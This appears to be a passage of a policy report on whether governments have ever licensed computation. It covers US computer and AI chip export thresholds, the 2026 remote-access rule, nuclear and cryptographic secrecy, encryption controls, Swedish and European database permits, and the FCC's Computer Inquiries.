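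Clinton had already said in January 2001 that he would support ending the controls because there was no meaningful measure, and that he kept them only because the 1997 law required it. The next administration changed the measure instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips had become good at to handle video and sound. The formula therefore overstated their ability at scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

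The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind scientific simulations use. It multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other machines. The result is in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). Under the new threshold of 0.75, an ordinary cluster needed a licence above 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.3), and a vector computer above 0.83 trillion. This was a more sensible measure of what officials wanted to control, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again not fully given Congress the reasons the law required.

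### Total processing performance

AI training mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which the 2006 formula left out. When the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, it needed a measure that counted them. The current measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

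According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the strictest controls apply to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The threshold is lower for chips with high performance relative to their area.

Officials can refuse these applications, so this is licensing in the strict sense. They can also change how often they refuse without changing the threshold. Until January 2026, they reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips.

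### Model weights in the Diffusion Rule

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), exporting advanced chips to any country would have required a licence or an exemption. Eighteen allies were exempt, many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive could expect refusal. Any single buyer outside the embargoed countries could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Adding up each buyer's chips partly answered GAO's objection about clusters.

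Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that the rule also created a new export category for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence unless an exception applied, and officials would have refused by default for every country except the same 18 allies. The rule could also cover weights produced abroad if the data centre ran on controlled American chips.

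Here 10^26 operations did trigger a licence requirement, but the licence was for moving the finished weights across a border. A developer in the United States could have trained the model without permission. Publishing the weights would not have needed a licence either, even though it makes them available abroad.

The rule had almost no practical effect. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the category for model weights.

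### Renting chips abroad

All these controls covered the sale of hardware or weights, but it was much less clear whether they covered renting time on a chip. BIS had advised that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this advice widely cited. A Chinese company that was not allowed to buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia, and many did. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that in November 2026 remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of its computing power suitable for training the most advanced models.

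The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad to get a licence if they know that the centre gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 H100s. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them.

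If a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another, the two companies together have access to 800 × 15,832 = 12.7 million TPP, so a supplier who knows this needs a licence to sell the centre any more controlled chips. Splitting the chips between two buildings that share workloads doesn't avoid the requirement, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The operator may need a licence even if it buys nothing, because BIS counts it as a transfer if the operator starts renting its existing chips to Chinese companies and passes the threshold. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

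Suppliers have to ask the data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns them. If the centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote access by third parties training models for companies from the listed countries. The only exemption is for computing that does nothing except rank, filter or suggest products and content, as a shopping site's recommendations do. According to ChinaTalk, a broad reading of this exemption could create a large loophole, since one likely customer of the biggest Malaysian sites runs a short-video platform.

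Twelve million TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s, is a low threshold. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about a year to perform 10^25. In under four months, they could perform the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. The United States thus requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with far less computing power than an American developer can use before having to report to California.

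The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have never left the country. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, for example, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a partial remedy, which it never made final. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models with possible malicious uses. These duties would have been far lighter than the licence now required abroad.

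### The dispute over authority

BIS's powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. The remote access rule follows that form by requiring a licence for the supply of chips or a change in their use. But WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to regulate a service, the provision of computing power by companies outside the United States, and doubts that the Act clearly allows this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it such a power, but Congress has not passed it. An agency may back a bill only to remove doubt about a power it already has, but a company challenging the rule would cite that support.

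The 90-day deadline for existing operators looks hardest to defend, because their chips are already abroad and neither the chips' location nor their use is changing. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift for these operators.

BIS also maintains that some of this renting was already illegal. A rule of October 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now interprets this to cover chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

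The Commerce Department's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A court would still have to decide whether the 2018 Act authorizes the rule.

### Exports and calculation at home

These rules disprove the broadest version of the critics' claim. The American government has licensed computer exports based on how fast the machines do arithmetic since at least 1992, and it now licenses the supply of rented computing power above a set amount. Because recommendation systems are exempt, officials also have to distinguish calculations by their purpose.

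The history gives less support to the fear that a threshold, once in law, will keep getting stricter. Every revision from 1994 to 2002 loosened the MTOPS threshold, because computer makers wanted the sales and officials could see ordinary machines overtaking it. Changes to the controls have been less consistent since 2022. The remote access rule's figure of 12 million TPP is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import each year without a licence, while some chip sales to China have become easier.

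A narrower version of the claim is true, because all these licences depended on a foreign buyer or customer. An American company could buy a 10,000 MTOPS computer in 1996, or rent 100,000 H100s in Virginia today, and run any calculation on them without asking an export official. The government justifies export licences by who receives the computing power. In 1996 the Japanese government could buy an American supercomputer without a licence, but the Chinese army needed one to buy the same machine. A licence to train a model within the country would need a different justification, namely that some calculations are too dangerous for anyone to run unsupervised. Export controls on encryption software raised this issue more directly than controls on computers did.

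Still, rules aimed at foreigners can affect everyone else, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did. An American start-up that rents chips in Malaysia can now expect to be asked who owns it.

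## Has mathematics ever been controlled? Cryptography and secret research

Export limits on computers restricted who could own a fast machine but not what the owner could calculate on it. Governments have occasionally claimed authority over mathematical or scientific work too, almost always because it related to nuclear weapons or codes. American officials have treated privately developed ideas as secret, asked to see papers before publication and required licenses to export encryption software. France went furthest, requiring official permission until 1999 to use strong encryption inside the country.

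### Ideas that are secret from the start

Most American government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them, but nuclear weapons data are "born classified", meaning they are secret from the moment they are created. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 version of the Act defines as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when officials remove them. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the Restricted Data rules apply even to an academic scientist who takes part in no federal research.

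The Act forbids disclosing the data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but it does not forbid the physicist to calculate.

The government used this power against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, and the editors sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued. That month, *Born Classified* (Goodale, 1979) pointed out that the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had ever classified or leaked the information.

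Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on 9 March and granted a longer injunction on 26 March. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, though a later judge or legislature could correct that error, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

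People who want international compute caps reason similarly when they argue that no later penalty could repair a permanent loss of human control. But almost any restriction passes this test if the feared catastrophe is large enough, so much depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Warren found only that the article could speed up a weapons programme, and he did not estimate the odds.

In June the magazine presented new evidence. Two government reports on hydrogen bombs, declassified by mistake, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, and one contained all three of the concepts that the government called the essential secret. Judge Warren could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. But in the court's second *Progressive* opinion (1979), he held that the mistake had not put them in the public domain, and he kept the injunction. MTSU's *United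 States v. Progressive Inc* records that the government gave up after other newspapers published the secret, and that the article appeared that November. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the ban at six months and nineteen days.

The Restricted Data rule itself is still in force.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

No equivalent law covered codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had the advanced mathematics of codes largely to itself until the 1970s. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of a new kind of cryptography, in which two people who have never met can agree on a secret key over an open line. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes a declassified internal history showing that the agency regarded their technique as classified, even though it accepted that they had used no classified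 material.

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from one of its members, Joseph Meyer, warning that publishing papers on cryptography might break the laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. Hellman and two students were due to present such papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

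Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the executive order on classified information prevented publication. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 might, if read broadly enough to count a public talk as an export, but it was unclear whether a prosecution on that basis would survive a First Amendment challenge. Hellman recalled being told less formally that the university would defend a prosecution but "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman presented the students' papers for them, and the government did nothing.

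Officials had a firmer legal power over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office, using a 1951 law, ordered Davida not to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents, under penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The letter gave no reason or end date and did not indicate how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October.

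Officials knew about Davida's device and Morland's article only because the people responsible had submitted them. The 1951 law would not have applied to an inventor who published without seeking a patent.

Inman then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less Pentagon control. The agency settled for a voluntary system. A study group formed in 1980, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, considered compulsory review of papers but rejected it, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. Under the system it recommended, authors could send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask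 for changes, and an author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals remained free to ignore the result.

Davida, the only dissenter, warned that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one, but no compulsory system followed. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Its main worry that year was that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Wallerstein doubted that the system would transfer easily to other sciences, since cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood them. In 1996 the National Research Council described the system as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research,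 whereas Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. It reviewed grant proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, and in 1980 it offered to pay for work by Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. Adleman feared that the results would become classified and eventually got a Foundation grant instead, on condition that officials could hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while they reviewed them. The NSA had earlier approved a proposal from Ronald Rivest, Adleman's co-inventor, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's history, the proposal's wording was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat". An official asked to license a training run would face a similar problem, because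 there would be no model to examine yet.

### Encryption as a munition

American law put encryption products on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, so a company needed a State Department licence to export them. The NSA advised on licensing decisions. By the mid-1990s the practical dividing line was a key length of 40 bits, and most products with longer keys stayed on the list.

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2^*n* possible keys, and an eavesdropper with no better method has to try them one after another. At a billion keys a second, trying all of them takes:

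- 40 bits: 1.1 × 10^12 keys, or about 18 minutes
- 56 bits: 7.2 × 10^16 keys, or about 2.3 years
- 128 bits: 3.4 × 10^38 keys, or about 10^22 years

The 40-bit line was therefore a kind of compute threshold, except that it limited the work an eavesdropper would need to do. Like other compute thresholds, it went out of date as machines got faster. Each extra bit doubles the eavesdropper's work, so if machines double in speed every 18 months, moving from 40 to 56 bits offsets 16 × 18 months, or 24 years, of hardware progress.

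The rules covered knowledge as well as products. Officials applied the restriction on technical data to open scientific meetings inside the United States, reasoning that a foreigner in the audience might take the information home. In a draft filing hosted by EFF, a digital-rights group, the law professor Peter Junger asked a court to stop the government from requiring a licence before he or any student disclosed unclassified information about cryptography. This was a plaintiff's reading of the rules, but Stanford's lawyer had thought a similar reading possible in 1977.

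In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export products of any key length to most customers outside embargoed countries after a single technical review. By then foreign firms were selling strong encryption, software companies had lobbied hard, few customers wanted key recovery, and an appeals court had treated source code as speech.

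The 40- and 56-bit limits had also stopped offering much protection. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of workstations. In July 1998 the digital-rights group that supported Junger found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, with a machine it had built for less than $250,000.

It is hard to separate the effects of the controls from what would have happened anyway. The Research Council committee, whose full 1996 report includes the history as an appendix, thought the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It found that they had also made strong encryption scarcer at home, since many companies preferred to sell one product everywhere. It recommended relaxing the controls but not abolishing them, and advised that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States. Inman later said that less foreign traffic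 had ended up encrypted than the NSA had feared, but he attributed this to the fact that hardly anyone outside governments had wanted encryption.

The NSA probably had more lasting influence through technical standards. The government issued the Data Encryption Standard, which used a 56-bit key, in 1977, and banks adopted it widely. Declassified records show that the agency pressed IBM, the designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. The Research Council gives IBM's original key length as 128 bits. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the standard. He later said the aim was to protect people and companies against anyone except a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort. About twenty years after the standard was issued, breaking it cost $250,000.

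Buyers abroad got weaker security, and some of the damage lasted longer than the rules. Many programs kept supporting the old export-strength keys for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers found two attacks, which they called FREAK and Logjam, that could trick modern browsers and websites into using those keys. Inman's view has since changed. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that in hindsight the more interesting question would have been how quickly the academics could make their systems available.

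The government also tried to build its own access into encryption. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let law enforcement recover the key. Almost every written comment opposed it. The government adopted it in 1994 as a voluntary standard, so Americans could still use any encryption they liked.

### Permission to encrypt in France

French citizens did not have that freedom. A law of 29 December 1990 required the Prime Minister's authorisation to supply, export or use encryption that kept messages secret. Tools that could only prove who had sent a message, or that nobody had altered it, needed just a declaration in advance. In this report's terms, the first requirement was a licence and the second was registration, and both applied to people inside the country.

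France's parliament loosened its controls on encryption in 1996, mainly for users who deposited their keys with an approved third party. In January 1999 Lionel Jospin's government announced that it would let people use encryption freely, having come to see it as necessary for privacy and for trade on the internet. Decrees that March allowed keys of up to 128 bits without authorisation, and a 2004 law declared that encryption could be used freely.

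Encrypting a message is a calculation, so the French rule disproves the claim that no government has ever required a licence to compute, even when exports are excluded. But the rule applied only to encryption, and a French company could run any other calculation without a licence, on as large a machine as it could afford.

### The request to pause, December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic openly published two attacks that its researchers had found with a Claude model (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and the other applied to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

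In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirm that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the findings do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers and are not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods. They do not name any algorithm, announce a pause in research, or mention a request for one.

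Public government statements support much of this. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on 2 December the NSA told agencies that work with national security systems to upgrade their encryption, but that the NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as calling the discovery new and valid.

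On 3 December The New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report when Faisal (2026) summarised it the next day in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request from the administration, but writes that it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

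If these reports are right, the NSA went further than it did with the academics. Inman's review applied to papers already written, whereas this request concerned whether to do the research at all. One fear among intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, is that China could steal the work, which would be impossible if the research were never done. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, because mathematics will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the history of Diffie and Hellman supports the argument. Which view is right depends on how far ahead the two laboratories are, since a pause is worth more if their rivals are years behind than if they are weeks behind.

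It was also a request, not an order, perhaps because the agency had no obvious law to use. Restricted Data covers nuclear subjects, and the 1951 law applies to patent applications. Export law can restrict what a company shares with foreigners, but that is different from telling its American staff to stop work. Still, a company has reason to comply with a request from an agency that also examines its products. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", in what amounts to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei names neither the models nor the legal basis. If the account is accurate, American developers already need something close to a licence to release their most capable models, with no published rule on when this applies.

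### Subject, key length and scale

| Control | Kind | Who decided | What triggered it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Secrecy | Atomic Energy Commission, later the Department of Energy | Nuclear subject matter | Since 1946 |
| Davida's secrecy order | Secrecy | Patent Office, at the NSA's request | A patent application on encryption | About two months |
| NSA review of papers | Publication, voluntary | NSA advised, authors decided | Cryptographic subject matter | A decade or more from the early 1980s |
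| American encryption exports | Export | State Department, then Commerce from 1996 | Key length | Largely relaxed in 2000 |
| French authorisation | Use | Prime Minister | Keeping messages secret, later also key length | 1990 to 1999 for most users |
| Reported NSA request | Research, voluntary | NSA asked, companies decided | Cryptographic subject matter | Unknown |

Officials based all these controls on what the work was about or how strong a code it produced, never on how much calculation it took. Even the key-length rules did not limit users' computing, because an ordinary PC could encrypt a page with a 128-bit key about as easily as with a 40-bit one. That made the rules hard to enforce, since officials had no large machine to look for. A frontier training run is much harder to hide, so the failure of encryption controls is weak evidence about whether a government could find one.

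The French system is the closest precedent for a domestic licence, and it lasted about eight years before a government concluded that it was hurting the people it was meant to protect. The comparison is limited because every bank and shop came to need encryption, while few companies will ever want to train a frontier model. The French experience would be more relevant if falling costs or a lower threshold brought ordinary businesses under a licence.

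The secrecy rules are more directly relevant to proposals to restrict algorithms, such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Like Restricted Data, the treaty would control ideas by subject, and officials would have to find out about work that can be done on a whiteboard. Even with a statute and a court order, the American government kept the hydrogen bomb concepts out of print for less than seven months.

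A rule about training compute would also have missed the kind of calculation that worried the NSA in December. The companies found the weaknesses while testing models, and running a model is inference, which the thresholds do not count. Using such a weakness to break a real key might take far more computing power, but the thresholds do not cover general computation either.

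## Have databases, statistics and ordinary software been licensed?

Encryption is a special case, but some countries have also licensed databases. Sweden began requiring permits for computer files about people in the 1970s and did not abolish the last of them until 1998. Norway had a similar system, while France and Britain chose milder ones. Critics of compute thresholds usually have databases, statistics and business software in mind when they say that computing has not been licensed. They are wrong about databases and closer to the truth about statistics and software, although governments have controlled some uses of both.

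### Sweden's permits for computer files

In the early 1960s Swedes mostly saw computers as harmless tools for engineers. According to the historian Ilshammar, by the end of the decade they saw computers as a symbol of large-scale technological society, and a dispute over the 1970 census turned this unease into a debate about privacy. Parliament passed the Data Act, the first national law of its kind, in 1973, and it took full effect in July 1974.

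The Act covered any computer file that held information about identifiable people. It had no minimum size, so a club needed a permit for its membership list, as an insurance company did for its customer records. Paper files were exempt. Files that parliament or the government had ordered needed no permit either, but the new Data Inspection Board had to give its opinion on them first.

*Delbetænkning om offentlige registre*, a 1976 report by a Danish committee considering a similar law, describes the application procedure. The applicant described the file and its purpose on a form with eleven annexes. The annexes covered where the data came from, how the computer would process them, who would receive them, how people could see and correct their own entries, and how the owner would keep the file secure. The Board had to grant the permit unless it had reason to expect an undue intrusion on privacy.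 It considered how much information the file would hold, how sensitive the information was, and what the people listed were likely to think of the file. Private bodies could not normally keep files on criminal records or illness.

A permit fixed the purpose of the file and could carry conditions, and the owner needed further permission to change or extend it. Under the version translated in JILT's *The Data Act 1973* (1996), a person who kept a file without a required permit risked a fine or up to a year in prison, and could lose the file. Because officials could refuse an application on its merits, the permit was a licence in the sense used earlier, and it applied to ordinary computing inside the country.

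The Board soon fell behind. By the end of June 1975 it had received 14,600 cases, about 970 for each of its 15 professional staff. It had dealt with about 4,000 applications, and some 10,000 were waiting. Officials judged that about 90% of the files, mainly payrolls, staff lists and customer lists, raised no particular privacy problem. For these the Board used a short form, which it stamped to grant the permit.

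The Board conceded that notification would have been enough for these files, but it still preferred permits because they kept it better informed about what was going on. The Danish committee, by contrast, unanimously considered notification sufficient for Denmark's public registers. It noted that permit systems needed the most staff and that the choice also depended on how much harm a file could do before officials checked it.

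Researchers complained that the Board's attitude had severely limited worthwhile projects. In the first year, the Central Bureau of Statistics spent about 4 million kronor in extra wages answering some 30,000 people who asked to see their own data, more than the Board's budget of 3.4 million for 1975/76. The Bureau argued that people had no real interest in whether every detail about them was correct in a file used only for statistics. The Act licensed the files of identifiable people on which much of Swedish statistics depended, though not statistics as such.

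### The reform of 1982

In 1981 an official committee proposed requiring permits only for especially sensitive files, and the change took effect the next year. Everyone else only had to notify the Board and pay an annual fee, and received a document called a *licens*. Despite its name, this was a form of registration, because the Board did not examine the notification on its merits and issued the *licens* merely as proof of receipt, according to an inquiry report published by the Swedish Government (1997). A single *licens* could cover several files.

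Some files still needed a real permit as well, including those with sensitive data or judgements about people, those on people who were not the owner's members, employees or customers, and most of those that drew on another file.

The reform was meant to free officials for inspections, but it mostly failed. The Swedish Government's *Datainspektionen kompetens effektivitet service* (2002), an official review of the Board's work, records that the number of permit cases kept rising while the number of inspections fell. The number of notified owners also rose, from 8,500 licences in 1983 to more than 38,500 in 1990. The main cause was the spread of computers. Another, according to the review, was that officials found it hard to separate sensitive from harmless data because many applications contained both. They spent much of their time examining processing that did not deserve it.

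By November 1988 the Board itself wanted to get rid of most permits. It told the justice ministry that most applications raised questions it had already settled, and that advising file owners did more for privacy than issuing permits, which tied up its staff. It expected personal computers to be as common as telephones in the 1990s, and concluded that officials could no longer protect privacy by examining each file in advance.

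### Permits and free speech

The Act also covered texts written on a computer, since they could mention people. Jacob Palme, a computer scientist and one of the Act's fiercest critics, recounts that the Board ordered him to close an electronic bulletin board (Palme, 1998). It later let him reopen it if the users avoided politics and religion, and required him to erase messages after two years. In another case the Board refused an author permission to write a book on a computer, but the government overturned the decision on appeal. The national news agency also applied for permission to store its own published articles electronically. In 1994 ministers decided that the constitutional protection for free expression applied to that archive, according to the Swedish Government's *Integritet offentlighet informationsteknik* (1997).

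Palme guessed that more than 99% of the internet documents that legally needed a permit did not have one. He complained that the Board imposed conditions on people who applied and usually left people who ignored the law alone. He was a campaigner and did not base his estimate on a count, but the official accounts also describe an office that could not keep up.

### Abolition

In 1993 a second inquiry recommended abolishing permits, and most of the bodies the government consulted agreed. From January 1995 the Board could write general rules for a whole sector, and owners who followed them no longer needed individual permits. The government postponed a completely new law until the European Union had settled its own rules.

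The 1997 inquiry called the Data Act modern for 1973 but out of date. It proposed following the EU directive closely, as Sweden was required to, but said that in the long run the law should concentrate on misuse instead of regulating something nearly everyone could do. The Personal Data Act replaced the old law on 24 October 1998. It ended the permits but kept a duty to notify, with wide exemptions, and required an advance check for especially risky processing.

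Norway kept its licensing system slightly longer. In 1999 the board of its data authority, Datatilsynet, heard nine appeals, most of them over file licence applications that officials had refused in whole or in part.

### France, Britain and the European duty to notify

France's law of 6 January 1978 followed a scandal over a government plan to link official files through a single identification number, so it was stricter with the state than with companies. A ministry could set up a file on citizens only after a new commission, the CNIL, had given its opinion. To override an unfavourable opinion, the government needed a decree approved by the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. A private company had to declare its file and could start using it once the CNIL had sent a receipt. Common types of file, such as payrolls, needed only a simplified declaration.

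French companies had to register, while ministries faced something close to a licence. In 2004 France moved to a more risk-based system, and some private files then also needed the CNIL's authorisation.

Britain moved more slowly. The government set up a committee in 1976 to advise on laws for computers that handled personal information, and published the committee's report in December 1978 (Hansard 1978). In March 1981 the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament that the government had decided in principle to legislate "when an opportunity offers" (Hansard 1981).

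Britain's Data Protection Act 1984 required most organisations that held personal data on computers to register with a Data Protection Registrar, and made it a crime to hold such data without registering. The Registrar could refuse applicants who seemed likely to break the Act's principles, but applicants could carry on while waiting for a decision, so the Act did not require approval in advance. Most British organisations that process personal data still pay an annual fee to the data protection authority, a remnant of this system.

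The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended a form of registration across the Union. Organisations had to notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer, though governments could simplify the duty or exempt low-risk processing. Authorities had to examine processing that posed specific risks before it began, and keep a public register of the rest.

The GDPR ended this general duty in May 2018. Recital 89 explains that notification had created administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The recital calls such general duties "indiscriminate" and says that procedures aimed at high-risk processing should replace them. Organisations now keep records and assess risky projects themselves. If an assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the authority,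 which normally has eight weeks to give advice and can forbid the processing.

The Swedish Board had reached much the same conclusion thirty years earlier. The European case is a bigger problem for people who defend registration as harmless, because it shows that even a duty to notify can produce paperwork without much protection. But the directive applied to almost every employer in Europe, whereas an office that receives a few dozen notices a year about very large models can read them all.

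### The American decision to leave data processing alone

The United States never had a general licence for databases. Its best example of a regulator deliberately holding back is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. In the 1960s businesses began to rent time on distant computers over telephone lines. Telephone companies had to file their prices and get the FCC's permission for new interstate lines, and it was unclear whether companies selling computing over those lines should follow the same rules. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three inquiries into the question, now known as the Computer Inquiries.

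In its first decision, in 1971, the FCC chose to regulate message switching, in which a computer passes on a message without altering its content, but not data processing, in which a computer stores, retrieves, sorts or calculates. Large telephone companies could offer data processing only through a separate subsidiary, so that they could not use their telephone revenue to undercut competitors.

Many services combined communications with data processing. A network that passed messages between airlines and also kept count of their unsold seats would have been a hybrid, and the FCC had to decide which activity was the main one. It had the same problem with equipment. In 1976 the FCC's staff rejected AT&T's plan to offer a terminal called the Dataspeed 40/4 as a communications service, arguing that the terminal processed data, but the commissioners overruled them.

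In 1980 the FCC tried to draw a clearer line between basic and enhanced services. A basic service, such as a telephone call, carried information from one place to another unchanged, and remained regulated. An enhanced service, such as voicemail, did anything more, like changing the content or format of the information or letting the customer interact with stored data. Translating between the formats of two computer networks also counted as enhanced, even if the customer only wanted the data to arrive, and the FCC later granted telephone companies exceptions for it.

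The third decision, in 1986, kept the distinction but replaced the requirement for separate subsidiaries with rules on equal access to the network. A federal appeals court threw out much of that decision in 1990, and in 1994 it rejected part of the FCC's second attempt.

Congress adopted a similar distinction in 1996, between telecommunications and information services, and the dispute shifted to internet access. The FCC classed cable broadband as an information service in 2002, put broadband under telecommunications rules in 2015, took it out in 2017 and put it back in 2024. An appeals court struck down the 2024 change in January 2025.

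The FCC studied commercial computing and chose not to apply its licensing law to it, which gives opponents of regulating computation a better precedent than if no regulator had considered the question. The FCC reasoned that the data processing market was competitive and did not need the controls designed for a telephone monopoly. This reasoning doesn't settle whether to license something dangerous, since a competitive market can still produce dangerous goods.

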